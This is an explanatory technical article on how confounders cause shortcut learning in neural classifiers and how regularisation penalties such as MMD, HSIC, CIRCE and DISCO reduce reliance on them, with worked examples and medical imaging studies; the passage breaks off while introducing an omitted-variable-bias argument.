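# Removing spurious confounders from neural classifiers with regularisation

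## What is a confounded classifier, and what would an unconfounded one do?

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It computes these probabilities using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs through a collection of labelled examples and changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are on average. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For each example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Researchers call minimising this average, with no further correction, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or more simply, plain training.

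The loss depends only on the network's answers, not on how it reaches them. If most of the pneumonia images in a collection come from one hospital, and that hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable trace, a network can lower its loss by detecting the scanner. The scanner is then a confounder, an attribute that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. A watermark or a patient's age can also be a confounder.

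In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call the resulting failure shortcut learning, and define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under harder test conditions. In their toy example, a three-layer network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned location rather than shape.

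Regularisation is a general way of steering training towards some solutions and away from others. It adds a second term, the regulariser or penalty, so that training minimises

average prediction loss + λ × penalty

where the number λ sets the penalty's strength. To deal with a confounder, the penalty has to grow with the classifier's reliance on it. At λ = 0 this is plain training. At a very large λ the penalty swamps everything else, and the winner may be a classifier that returns the same answer for every input; Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, point out that such a constant output is perfectly stable and perfectly useless. The aim lies in between, and the standard for it is the unconfounded model: the same network trained on data in which confounder and label are independent.

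### A sign and a marker

Suppose half the patients in a training set have a disease that often causes a visible sign in images. The sign appears in 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones. The images also contain a marker, such as a sticker that one clinic puts on its films, which appears on 95% of the images of diseased patients and 5% of the images of healthy ones. Among patients with the same true label, the sign and the marker are independent.

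The best possible prediction weighs each clue by how much likelier it is under one label than under the other. The sign is 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one, so its presence raises the log-odds of disease by ln 4 = 1.39, and its absence lowers them by the same amount. For the marker the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the step is ln 19 = 2.94. The log-odds start from zero because the classes are equally common, and the steps simply add up because the clues are independent given the label:

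log-odds of disease = ±1.39 ± 2.94

When the sign and marker agree, the total is 4.33 in their shared direction, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%. When they disagree, the total is 1.56 in the marker's direction, so the best predictor gives the class indicated by the marker a probability of 83%. Counting images also gives 83%. Out of 1,000 training images, the sign and marker disagree in 230, and the marker is right in 190 of those.

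So the best predictor on the training data labels an image diseased whenever the marker is present and healthy whenever it is absent. The table compares this predictor with a classifier that uses only the sign. The marker is equally common in both classes in the balanced test set. In the inverted test set, it appears on 5% of diseased images and 95% of healthy ones.

| Classifier | Data like the training set | Balanced data | Inverted data |
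|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor on the training data | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Sign only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The best predictor has a cross-entropy of 0.16 per training image, against 0.50 for the sign-only classifier. A perfect optimiser with unlimited data will therefore arrive at the best predictor, and collecting more images in the same way will not change that. If the penalty is zero for the sign-only classifier, λ times the best predictor's penalty must exceed the difference of 0.34 for the sign-only classifier to have the lower total loss.

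If we train the same network on data in which half of each class carries the marker, the marker's ratio is 0.50/0.50 = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the best predictor uses the sign alone. It scores 80% however the marker is distributed in the test set. On any test set that resembles the confounded training data, that is 15 points worse than the confounded classifier.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They consider all the data distributions that differ from the training data only in how often the confounder occurs with each label. One of these is the unconfounded distribution, in which the confounder is equally common under every label. They assume that the label affects the image only through some true signal, which the image fully reveals. Under this assumption, the best predictor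 on the unconfounded distribution depends only on the true signal, and its expected error is the same on all of these distributions. In the example, the sign is the true signal, and the row of 80s shows the constant error.

The marker example is a hard case because the confounder predicts the label better than the true signal does. Many shortcuts don't have this advantage. Makar and colleagues mostly study settings where the true signal would be enough for the best possible score on the training distribution, yet networks given ordinary training still use the background of a photograph. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from TU Darmstadt, gives several explanations. Ordinary training tends to pick up whatever is easier to learn, and it tends towards shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, as with the sign and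 the marker. Very large networks make the problem worse because they can memorise the few training images that contradict the shortcut. When the true signal suffices, a regularisation penalty only has to select among solutions that fit the training data equally well, but in the marker example it has to outweigh a real gain in accuracy.

Either way, something in the data must distinguish the signal from the confounder. In the example, the 5% of images in which the marker contradicts the label provide this distinction. Kavak and colleagues state the requirement as overlap: every value of the confounder must occur with every label, however rarely. If the marker appeared on all the diseased images and none of the healthy ones, no method could separate marker from disease without further guidance. The stars and moons had this problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that a network cannot infer from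 those training pictures that shape is the intended rule and location the shortcut.

### Two senses of "confounder"

In causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, a confounder is roughly a common cause: it affects two variables and so makes them go together, whether or not either affects the other. Age is one in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, since it bears both on the risk of the disease and on how a brain looks in a scan. (Leaving such a variable out of a regression gives what economists call omitted variable bias.)

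Machine-learning researchers often use "confounder" more loosely, for any misleading attribute, and the two senses can refer to different things. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of classifiers trained on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, which learn the background because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. On the survey's causal reading, the bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. Those characteristics are the confounder in the strict sense, even though the classifier should rely on them, and the background is one of their effects. The survey therefore recommends calling the misleading feature a "shortcut" and keeping "confounder" for common causes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain more broadly that research communities with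 the same aim use different vocabularies and mostly cite their own members.

The broad sense of "confounder" is the useful one for regularisation, because the remedy depends little on where the link comes from. Kavak and colleagues distinguish three origins. The link can come from a common cause, from selection (two unrelated reasons for going into hospital become associated among hospital patients), or from a mediator, which the disease causes and which then shows in the image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes what looks like a mediator. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse, and a classifier that has learned to find tubes could miss the untreated patients in an emergency department. If the assumptions of Kavak and colleagues hold, including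 that the researcher has recorded all the relevant attributes, one condition on the classifier's output deals with all three origins.

The broad sense does not settle which attributes deserve a penalty. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such correlations can be dependable. The tides correlate with how bright the night is because both follow the moon, and predicting one from the other would work well for a very long time. The choice of attributes also depends on the task. Someone classifying habitats would want the classifier to use the water and ignore the bird. Kavak and colleagues allow for this by letting the user exempt mediators that carry useful information, but a person still has to make that judgement before training starts.

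### How researchers measure the damage

Researchers usually test a classifier on a randomly held-out part of the data, which contains the same link between confounder and label as the rest. Average accuracy on that part therefore overstates how well the classifier will do elsewhere, as Delzer and Bender stress. In the marker example, it would be 95%. Benchmarks for this problem therefore use test data in which the link is deliberately broken.

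In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) built training sets in which label and confounder matched in 95% of the images and both labels were about equally common. One set pairs fluid around the lungs with the patient's sex, another pairs deposits in the retina with an artificial image filter, and a third pairs handwritten digits with stroke thickness. They tested every classifier on the original test data, on a balanced selection with no link between label and confounder, and on an inverted selection in which 95% of the images showed the combinations that were rare in training. A classifier that ignores the confounder should score about the same on all three.

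For most of their datasets, Kavak and colleagues train a network on biased data with no correction, which gives a lower bound. They also train the same network on unbiased data, and this unconfounded model gives an upper bound. They test all models on unbiased images. On their version of the bird photographs, the lower bound is a balanced accuracy of 0.730 and the upper bound is 0.908. The main comparison by Müller and Berens has no such upper bound, so it shows how much each method improves on plain training but not how far it falls short of an unconfounded model.

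Kavak and colleagues use an unbiased validation set to choose among their trained models, and so among values of λ. This makes the methods look better than they would in practice, because someone with only confounded data has no such set. For this reason, Delzer and Bender deliberately keep the strong link in their validation data, and they find that it leaves too few exceptions to choose settings reliably.

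Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ for the same classifier. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes. If 10% of patients are ill, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy is easy to confuse with accuracy on a balanced test set, which is a test set with no link between label and confounder. Balanced accuracy only evens out the labels, so it can be computed on a test set that still has that link, and plain accuracy can be computed on one that doesn't.

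AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on where the user draws the line between "ill" and "healthy". This makes classifiers easier to compare, but it can also hide the harm from confounding. In the marker example, the best predictor on the confounded training data gets half its answers wrong on balanced data but still has an AUROC of 0.65, because it ranks images with the sign above images without it when their marker status is the same.

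A real marker had a similar effect on a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. With the ink, the share of harmless moles that the classifier correctly classified as benign fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the melanoma scores enough to push many harmless moles over the threshold but left much of the ranking intact. The researchers suspect that ink was common on the melanomas in the training images, but they did not test this.

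Worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the lowest accuracy in any group of test examples that share the same label and confounder value. The marker example has four such groups. The marker-following classifier gets everything right in the two groups where marker and label match and everything wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The sign-only classifier is 80% accurate in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is 80%.

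None of these scores says by itself how close a corrected classifier has come to an unconfounded one. For that one can use the share of the gap closed, with all three scores taken from the same balanced test set:

share of the gap closed = (corrected − confounded) / (unconfounded − confounded)

If the confounded classifier scores 50% and the unconfounded one scores 80%, a corrected classifier that scores 71% has closed 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. This share is negative if the correction lowered the score. It means little when the gap is only a point or two, because scores can vary that much between training runs. The share measured in AUROC may also differ from the share measured in accuracy.

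### Hospitals and cameras

One of the best-documented medical cases is the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, who collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because these rates differ so much, ranking patients from the two systems by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both systems reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Within each system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. At the third system, in Indiana, it was 0.815.

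They then compared what amounts to confounded and unconfounded training. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the score at the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The rise is beyond doubt, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the error margins of the two Indiana scores overlap.

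A confounder can do harm even when its correlation with the label is much weaker than the 0.9 in the marker example. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compared two devices from the same product line that image tissue using laser light and ultrasound. Even after the images had been cleaned of known artefacts, a network could tell the devices apart perfectly, while the disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, was hard to detect (an AUROC of about 0.77). The disease classifiers showed bias once the correlation between device and disease in the training data reached 0.25. At that correlation, the marker in our example could never outweigh the sign. But the evidence in real images varies in strength, so a weak clue that is easy to detect can change the prediction in borderline cases.

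Shortcuts also arise in pretrained vision encoders, large networks that turn images into features for other classifiers to use. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines traces that people would not notice, such as those left by JPEG compression or the make of the camera. The researchers recompressed the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so that each class tended to have its own compression setting, and trained networks with this link at several strengths. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same class-specific compression and fell on the original test images, though the fall was noticeable only for the stronger links.

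The networks also became better at identifying how an image had been resized and which make of camera had taken it, although the experiment had tied neither to the labels. Stojnić and colleagues found weak links between compression and class in ordinary data too, in two versions of ImageNet. Encoders trained on the version with the stronger link were more sensitive to such traces. The two versions also differ in many other ways, so the recompression experiment is better evidence that the link itself causes this sensitivity.

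## How does a penalty on statistical dependence work when the confounder is labelled?

Many datasets record the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age for every image. Researchers can use this record during training to measure how strongly the classifier's output depends on the confounder, written B below, and add that measurement to the loss as the penalty. The network receives only the image as input, and B is used only to compute the penalty, so the trained classifier can be used without knowing B.

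Before choosing a measure of dependence, one has to decide whether the output should be independent of B across the whole dataset or within each class, because the wrong choice penalises correct answers.

### Unconditional or conditional independence

Unconditional independence means that the output has the same distribution at every value of B. In the marker example, 95% of patients with marked images and 5% of those with unmarked images are ill, so a perfect classifier outputs "disease" at those rates. The sign-only classifier does so for 77% of the marked images and 23% of the unmarked ones. A penalty on unconditional dependence raises the loss of both classifiers, even though neither uses the marker.

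Training under this requirement can also leave a classifier still relying on the marker, but as evidence against disease. Suppose that a classifier can use both the sign and the marker, can decide some cases at random, and must call the same share of marked and unmarked images diseased. Its best possible accuracy on the training data is 54%. It can reach this by calling every unmarked image with the sign diseased, but only 30% of the marked images with the sign.

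Conditional independence given the label only compares patients with the same true label. The perfect classifier satisfies it, and so does the sign-only classifier, which outputs "disease" for 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, with or without the marker. The marker-following classifier violates it because it recognises all the diseased patients who have the marker and none of those who don't. When B is a protected attribute such as sex, fairness researchers call unconditional independence demographic parity and conditional independence equalised odds.

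Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that the conditional version also gives stable performance. They assume that the label and confounder both affect the image but neither causes the other. The expected error on any test population is then a weighted average of the errors in four groups: diseased and marked, diseased and unmarked, healthy and marked, and healthy and unmarked. If only the link between marker and disease changes, the four errors stay the same and weight moves only between the marked and unmarked groups within each label. Conditional independence makes the two errors within each label equal, so moving the weight does not change the expected error.

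Whether a classifier's output should be independent of the confounder unconditionally or given the label depends on what causes what. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives the right condition from a stricter ideal, counterfactual invariance, which means that the output for an individual example would not change if its confounder had been different. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes what appears in a scan, counterfactual invariance implies independence given the label. The input can also cause the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading its text. The confounder in that case might be how positive the review is. If a common cause such as the type of product links sentiment to votes, and there is no selection, counterfactual invariance implies unconditional independence. If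 selection creates the link instead, and the link is purely spurious, it implies independence given the label.

To test this, Veitch's team fine-tuned the language model BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they added an artificial confounder to common words, for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx" in some reviews, and then swapped the confounder in the test reviews. The label caused the text in this experiment, and the conditional penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the unconditional penalty. In a second experiment, where the task was to tell whether a product was in the clothing category, the unconditional penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. One possible reason, suggested by the marker example, is that a classifier can satisfy the wrong condition by using the confounder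 in reverse. On the helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, the unconditional penalty gave the best accuracy under shifts, as the theory predicts.

Even the right condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because it compares groups rather than individuals. Adding the marker could raise the output for some diseased patients and lower it for others without changing the overall distribution. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of independence conditions implies counterfactual invariance. For discrete variables, almost none of the causal models that satisfy the conditions are invariant (the invariant ones have measure zero). This result does not describe how trained networks tend to behave, and in the experiments by Veitch and colleagues, reducing the matching kind of dependence did make individual predictions steadier.

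### Changing the population with weights

Unconditional independence becomes the right requirement if label and confounder are themselves independent. Makar and colleagues create this situation by giving each training example the weight

u(y, b) = P(y) × P(b) / P(y, b)

The numerator is the share that a pair of label and confounder would have under independence, and the denominator is its share in the training data. In the marker example, half the patients are ill and half the images carry the marker, so each of the four pairs would have a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The weights are therefore:

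- common pairs (diseased and marked, healthy and unmarked): 0.25/0.475 = 0.53
- rare pairs (diseased and unmarked, healthy and marked): 0.25/0.025 = 10

Out of 1,000 images, the 50 exceptions now count for as much as the other 950 together. As with unconfounded training data, the best predictor now uses the sign alone. It calls half the marked images and half the unmarked ones diseased, and a penalty on unconditional dependence no longer conflicts with accuracy. The full objective is

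weighted prediction loss + λ × weighted MMD²

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the network's features for marked images differ in distribution from its features for unmarked ones.

With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough. With limited data, they make training noisy because the results depend heavily on a few images with large weights. The usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) makes the 1,000 weighted images equivalent to about 190 unweighted ones. The penalty compensates by restricting which classifiers training can choose. For linear classifiers, Makar's team show that capping the MMD at τ limits the classifier's weight along the direction in which average marked and unmarked images differ to at most τ divided by the distance between those averages. The restriction is therefore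 tightest for conspicuous confounders, such as a background that fills most of a photograph. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that the expected error on any shifted population exceeds the error on the unconfounded population by less than 2τ.

Without the weights, the penalty causes the problem described above. Makar's team prove, again for linear classifiers, that the best invariant classifier has an MMD above zero on confounded data, so pushing the MMD below that value reduces accuracy. They observed this loss on chest X-rays in which 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. On test data with the same link between sex and pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.75 with the unweighted penalty and 0.85 with the weighted one. When pneumonia was equally common in both sexes, it was 0.70 with the unweighted penalty and 0.75 with the weighted one.

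A conditional penalty is correct in theory without any weights, but it scored only 0.71 on the second test set. Makar's team suspect small batches weaken it. Networks train on a few dozen or a few hundred examples at a time, and a conditional penalty has to split each batch by label before comparing confounder values. In the marker example, a batch of 64 images contains on average 1.6 images of each rare pair, and one batch in five contains no unmarked diseased patient.

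A network can also overfit the penalty, so that the dependence disappears on the training images but remains on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore recompute the MMD on held-out data, discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest.

### Ways to measure dependence

**Maximum mean discrepancy.** The MMD between two distributions is the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class can produce between them. Researchers usually define the class through a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two values are. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is then

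MMD² = mean k(marked, marked) + mean k(unmarked, unmarked) − 2 × mean k(marked, unmarked)

where each mean runs over pairs of outputs. If both groups have the same distribution, pairs across the groups are as similar as pairs within them, and the sum is zero. For the conditional version, Veitch and colleagues compute the MMD separately among examples with each label and add the results.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size n, which is manageable. The main limitation is that MMD compares groups, so a confounder with m categories requires m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, and a continuous one such as age has to be divided into bands. To measure dependence on B, the two samples must be the outputs at different values of B. Müller and Berens instead minimise the MMD between two halves of a representation, which does not test whether the halves are independent, because a variable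 and an exact copy of it have the same distribution but are completely dependent.

**Kernel criteria.** The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works for confounders of any type. It measures whether examples with similar confounder values also tend to have similar outputs. With a kernel k for the output f and a kernel l for the confounder, it is

HSIC = E[k(f, f′) l(B, B′)] + E[k(f, f′)] × E[l(B, B′)] − 2 E[k(f, f′) l(B, B″)]

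where E stands for an average and the primes mark other examples drawn independently. With suitable kernels, including Gaussian ones, HSIC is zero only under independence. It also needs about n² operations per batch.

HSIC measures unconditional dependence. Park and Muandet define a conditional version, HSCIC, in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020). For each label value y it is

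HSCIC(y) = ‖μ(f, B | y) − μ(f | y) ⊗ μ(B | y)‖

Here μ is the average of a distribution's kernel features, a long list of numbers that identifies the distribution, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The formula compares the joint distribution of output and confounder at label y with what it would be if the two were independent there. With a few classes, one can estimate the averages within each class. A continuous label, such as the angle of a face, rarely takes the same value twice, so the averages have to come from regressions on the label. HSCIC needs three regressions, and the two that involve the network's output have to be rerun on every batch because the output changes at every training step.

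Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid these repeated regressions with a criterion called CIRCE. They use one regression, from the label to features of the confounder, and fit it on separate data before training starts. The penalty then measures how the network's output varies with the residual, which is the part of the confounder that the label does not predict:

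CIRCE = ‖E[φ(f) ⊗ ψ(Y) ⊗ (ψ(B) − E[ψ(B) | Y])]‖²

where φ and ψ are kernel features. The marker example shows why this works. Since 95% of diseased patients have the marker, the residual is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for a marked diseased patient and −0.95 for an unmarked one. Averaged over the diseased patients, output times residual comes to

0.0475 × (mean output for marked patients − mean output for unmarked patients)

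which is zero exactly when the two means agree. Kernel features of the output extend the comparison from the mean to the whole distribution, and those of the label prevent differences in one class from cancelling those in another.

Kernel features of the confounder also matter, because plain residuals can miss a curved relationship. Pogodin's team built images in which the position of a shape depended on the square of the confounder's residual. A residual distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, so a measure based on plain residuals hardly penalised the shortcut and did poorly. CIRCE, which uses kernel features, did best.

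**Mutual information.** The mutual information between output and confounder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. It is hard to calculate for high-dimensional features, so Müller and Berens use a second network, T, to estimate it from below:

mutual information ≥ E_true[T(f, B)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(f, B)]

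The first average runs over real pairs of output and confounder, and the second over pairs that have been shuffled at random. Training T to make the right-hand side as large as possible tightens the estimate, while the classifier learns to make it small. The drawback is that the estimate is only a lower bound. If T is too weak or lags behind the classifier, the penalty can be close to zero while a strong dependence remains. (Müller and Berens apply it between two halves of a representation, but the formula is the same.)

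**An adversary.** One can also skip the measurement and train a second classifier, the adversary, to predict B from the network's features. The network that produces the features then minimises

loss for predicting Y − λ × loss for predicting B

so it gains when the adversary fails. A gradient reversal layer makes this possible in one pass. It leaves the features unchanged on their way to the adversary but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back, so that each step improves the adversary and changes the features to its disadvantage. This avoids comparing pairs of examples, but the two networks chase each other, and a failing adversary may simply be badly trained.

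Müller and Berens's version has another weakness for this purpose, which is that the adversary does not use the label, so the method aims at unconditional independence. In the marker example, an adversary that receives only the sign can guess the marker correctly 77% of the time, because both go together with the disease. Features that prevent this would have to hide the sign as well as the marker. Giving the adversary the true label removes the need to hide the sign, because the adversary can then guess the marker correctly 95% of the time from the label alone, and the sign does not improve its guesses.

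**Distance covariance.** This measure has the same form as HSIC, with distances in place of similarities:

dCov² = E[|f − f′| |B − B′|] + E|f − f′| × E|B − B′| − 2 E[|f − f′| |B − B″|]

The penalty is zero only when the variables it compares are independent, and it works for continuous variables and for vectors. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses it because it requires neither an adversary nor a kernel bandwidth, the setting that determines how close two values must be to count as similar.

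For conditional independence, the method computes the distance covariance within each class and takes an average weighted by the fourth power of each class's frequency. This average is zero only if every class has zero dependence, so the weights don't matter in theory, but they can matter a great deal in practice. If 10% of patients are ill, their class receives 0.1⁴/(0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴), or about 0.015%, of the total weight, so dependence within it is almost unpenalised.

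Shi and colleagues apply the penalty to the network's features rather than its output. If the features are independent of the confounder given the label, so is the output of any classifier trained on them. Kavak and colleagues penalise only the final output, which is a weaker restriction because the inner layers may keep information about the confounder if it helps to extract the true signal. The output penalty is enough for a hospital that wants one finished classifier, but someone who publishes features for others to reuse has a reason to penalise the features.

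### DISCO step by step

Distance correlation divides the distance covariance by a measure of how much each variable varies on its own, which gives a number between 0 and 1. DISCO (Kavak et al., ICML 2026) computes conditional distance correlation fast enough for training. It starts from a batch of n examples, each with an output f, a confounder B and a label Y.

The first ingredients are two tables of distances between examples k and l:

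a_kl = |f_k − f_l| and b_kl = ‖B_k − B_l‖

Several confounders can enter the penalty as one vector B, which is useful because an output can be independent of each of two confounders and still depend on their combination.

Next come weights that restrict the comparison to examples with similar labels. For each reference example i, example j gets the weight

w_ij = K(Y_i, Y_j) / (sum of K(Y_i, Y_k) over all k)

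where K is a Gaussian kernel. If the labels are classes and the bandwidth is small, examples from the reference example's class share the weight equally and all others get practically none. A large bandwidth undermines the method. With labels coded 0 and 1 and the common formula K = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between the labels, a bandwidth σ of 1 gives an example from the other class 61% of the weight of one from the same class. The penalty then drifts towards unconditional dependence.

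The distances are then centred. For each reference example i, DISCO subtracts from every distance a_kl the weighted average distance of example k and that of example l, and adds back the overall weighted average. The same is done to b_kl. With stars for the centred distances, the local covariance is

V_i(f, B) = sum over k and l of w_ik × w_il × a*_kl × b*_kl

and the local correlation is V_i(f, B) / √(V_i(f, f) × V_i(B, B)). The penalty is the average of the local correlations over all reference examples.

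In a group of four diseased patients, suppose two have the marker and an output of 0.9, and two have no marker and an output of 0.6. The distance between outputs is 0 within each pair and 0.3 across pairs. The average is 0.15, counting each patient's zero distance to itself, so the centred distances are −0.15 and +0.15. The centred distances for the marker are −0.5 and +0.5. The signs always agree, so the covariance is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 and the correlation is 1, its maximum. If each pair instead had one output of 0.9 and one of 0.6, the products would cancel and the correlation would be zero.

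In the first case, the correlation would still be 1 if the outputs were 0.90 and 0.89, because moving all the outputs closer together reduces a covariance but not a correlation. To reduce the penalty, the network therefore has to reduce the marker's share of the variation in the output.

Centring the distances separately for every reference example is expensive, because it produces n tables of n × n numbers. For a batch of 1,024, one such array holds about 1.07 billion numbers and takes up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Kavak and colleagues avoid it by multiplying out the local covariance. The weighted averages of the centred distances are zero, so most of the terms cancel, leaving

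V_i = T1 + T2 − 2 × T3

- T1 is the weighted average of a_kl × b_kl over all pairs.
- T2 is the weighted average of a_kl times the weighted average of b_kl.
- T3 takes each example's average distance to the others in output, multiplies it by its average distance in confounder, and averages the products.

For the four patients this gives 0.15 + 0.075 − 2 × 0.075 = 0.075, as before. Multiplying n × n tables gives all three terms for all reference examples at once. Memory therefore grows with n² instead of n³, and each table for a batch of 1,024 takes about 4 megabytes. The number of arithmetic operations still grows with n³, but graphics processors multiply such tables very quickly.

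The complete training loss is

average prediction loss + λ × DISCO(f, B | Y)

In the marker example, the best predictor on the training data has a conditional distance correlation of 0.78 and the sign-only classifier has zero. The sign-only classifier's prediction loss is 0.34 higher, so its total loss is lower once λ exceeds 0.34/0.78 = 0.44. With the plain distance covariance, the best predictor's penalty would be only 0.0069, because so few patients are exceptions to the link between marker and disease, and λ would have to be about 50. Dividing the covariance by the variation, as the correlation does, keeps λ in a convenient range even when exceptions are rare.

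Kavak's team timed the conditional penalties on a dataset of faces, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The table gives seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data).

| Penalty | Types of confounder | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional MMD | categories | 36.0 | out of memory |
| HSCIC | any | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| CIRCE | any | 21.0 | 28.3 |
| DISCO, without the factorisation | any | 38.5 | out of memory |
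| DISCO, with the factorisation | any | 22.6 | 29.1 |

The factorisation makes DISCO about as fast as the kernel criteria. HSCIC's extra regressions add little time here, so CIRCE improves on it more by giving steadier estimates than by running faster. The result for MMD presumably reflects how the researchers programmed it, because its formula requires only pairs of examples. DISCO also has fewer settings to choose (λ and the bandwidth over the labels). Kavak's team tried 36 combinations of settings for DISCO, 108 for HSCIC and 125 for CIRCE.

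### What DISCO guarantees, and when

A disease can be connected to a classifier's output by several routes. The classifier should use the direct one, in which the disease itself changes the image. The other routes run through confounders, whether these come from a common cause, selection or a mediator. In the theorem behind DISCO, Kavak and colleagues prove that if the output is independent of all these confounders given the label, the unwanted routes have no effect on it. They call such a predictor causally stable. Causal stability concerns effects averaged over patients who share the same recorded attributes, not the effect on each individual, so the theorem doesn't contradict the negative result about counterfactual invariance.

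Even a constant output is causally stable, so Kavak's team also show that, among the predictors that satisfy the condition, the one that best fits the training labels has the strongest connection to the disease along the direct route.

Both results assume that the label causes the image. They also assume exact independence in the whole population, whereas training only reduces an estimate of dependence on each batch. This estimate is never negative, so chance patterns in a small batch produce a positive penalty even for a classifier that ignores the confounder.

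DISCO also requires overlap, meaning that P(B = b | Y = y) > 0 for every confounder value b and label y. If all diseased patients had the marker and no healthy ones did, every distance between confounder values within a class would be zero, and so would the covariance with any output. DISCO counts the resulting 0/0 as zero, so even a classifier that relied entirely on the marker would receive no penalty. Reweighting fails more visibly, because the weight for a missing pair of label and confounder value requires division by zero.

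This approach also requires the researcher to have recorded every relevant confounder. If the hospital is recorded but the scanner is not, the penalty can remove dependence on the hospital while the classifier continues to use the scanner. Kavak's team argue that penalising the known confounders is still the best available approximation, provided the image contains no usable stand-ins for the hidden ones. They tested this on artificial images where the task was to judge a shape's size, and its horizontal and vertical positions were both confounders. Penalising both positions almost eliminated their influence on the output. Penalising only the horizontal position made the classifier much less sensitive to both, but some influence remained.

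## Is a classifier that ignores the confounder the same as an unconfounded one?

Dependence penalties push a classifier towards outputs that do not vary with the confounder. The unconfounded model has no such constraint, so it will use information about the confounder if that helps it detect the true signal. In the marker example this makes no difference, because the unconfounded model uses the sign alone. In other cases, even a penalty that works perfectly leaves a difference between the penalised classifier and the unconfounded model.

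### Shortcut learning as omitted variable bias

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that shortcut learning is a form of omitted variable bias. This error arises when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and correlates with the included variables. Statisticians usually correct it by adding the missing variable. Deep-learning researchers have mostly tried to remove the variable's influence from the predictions instead, which Pfeuffer and colleagues think is usually a mistake.

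The motivating example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse correlates with sex for social reasons, and a scan reveals a person's sex. The network therefore predicts a higher risk for any male-looking brain, even one with no sign of the disorder.

The argument assumes that the image X and the confounder B make separate contributions to the label:

E[Y | X, B] = β0 + f_X(X) + f_B(B)

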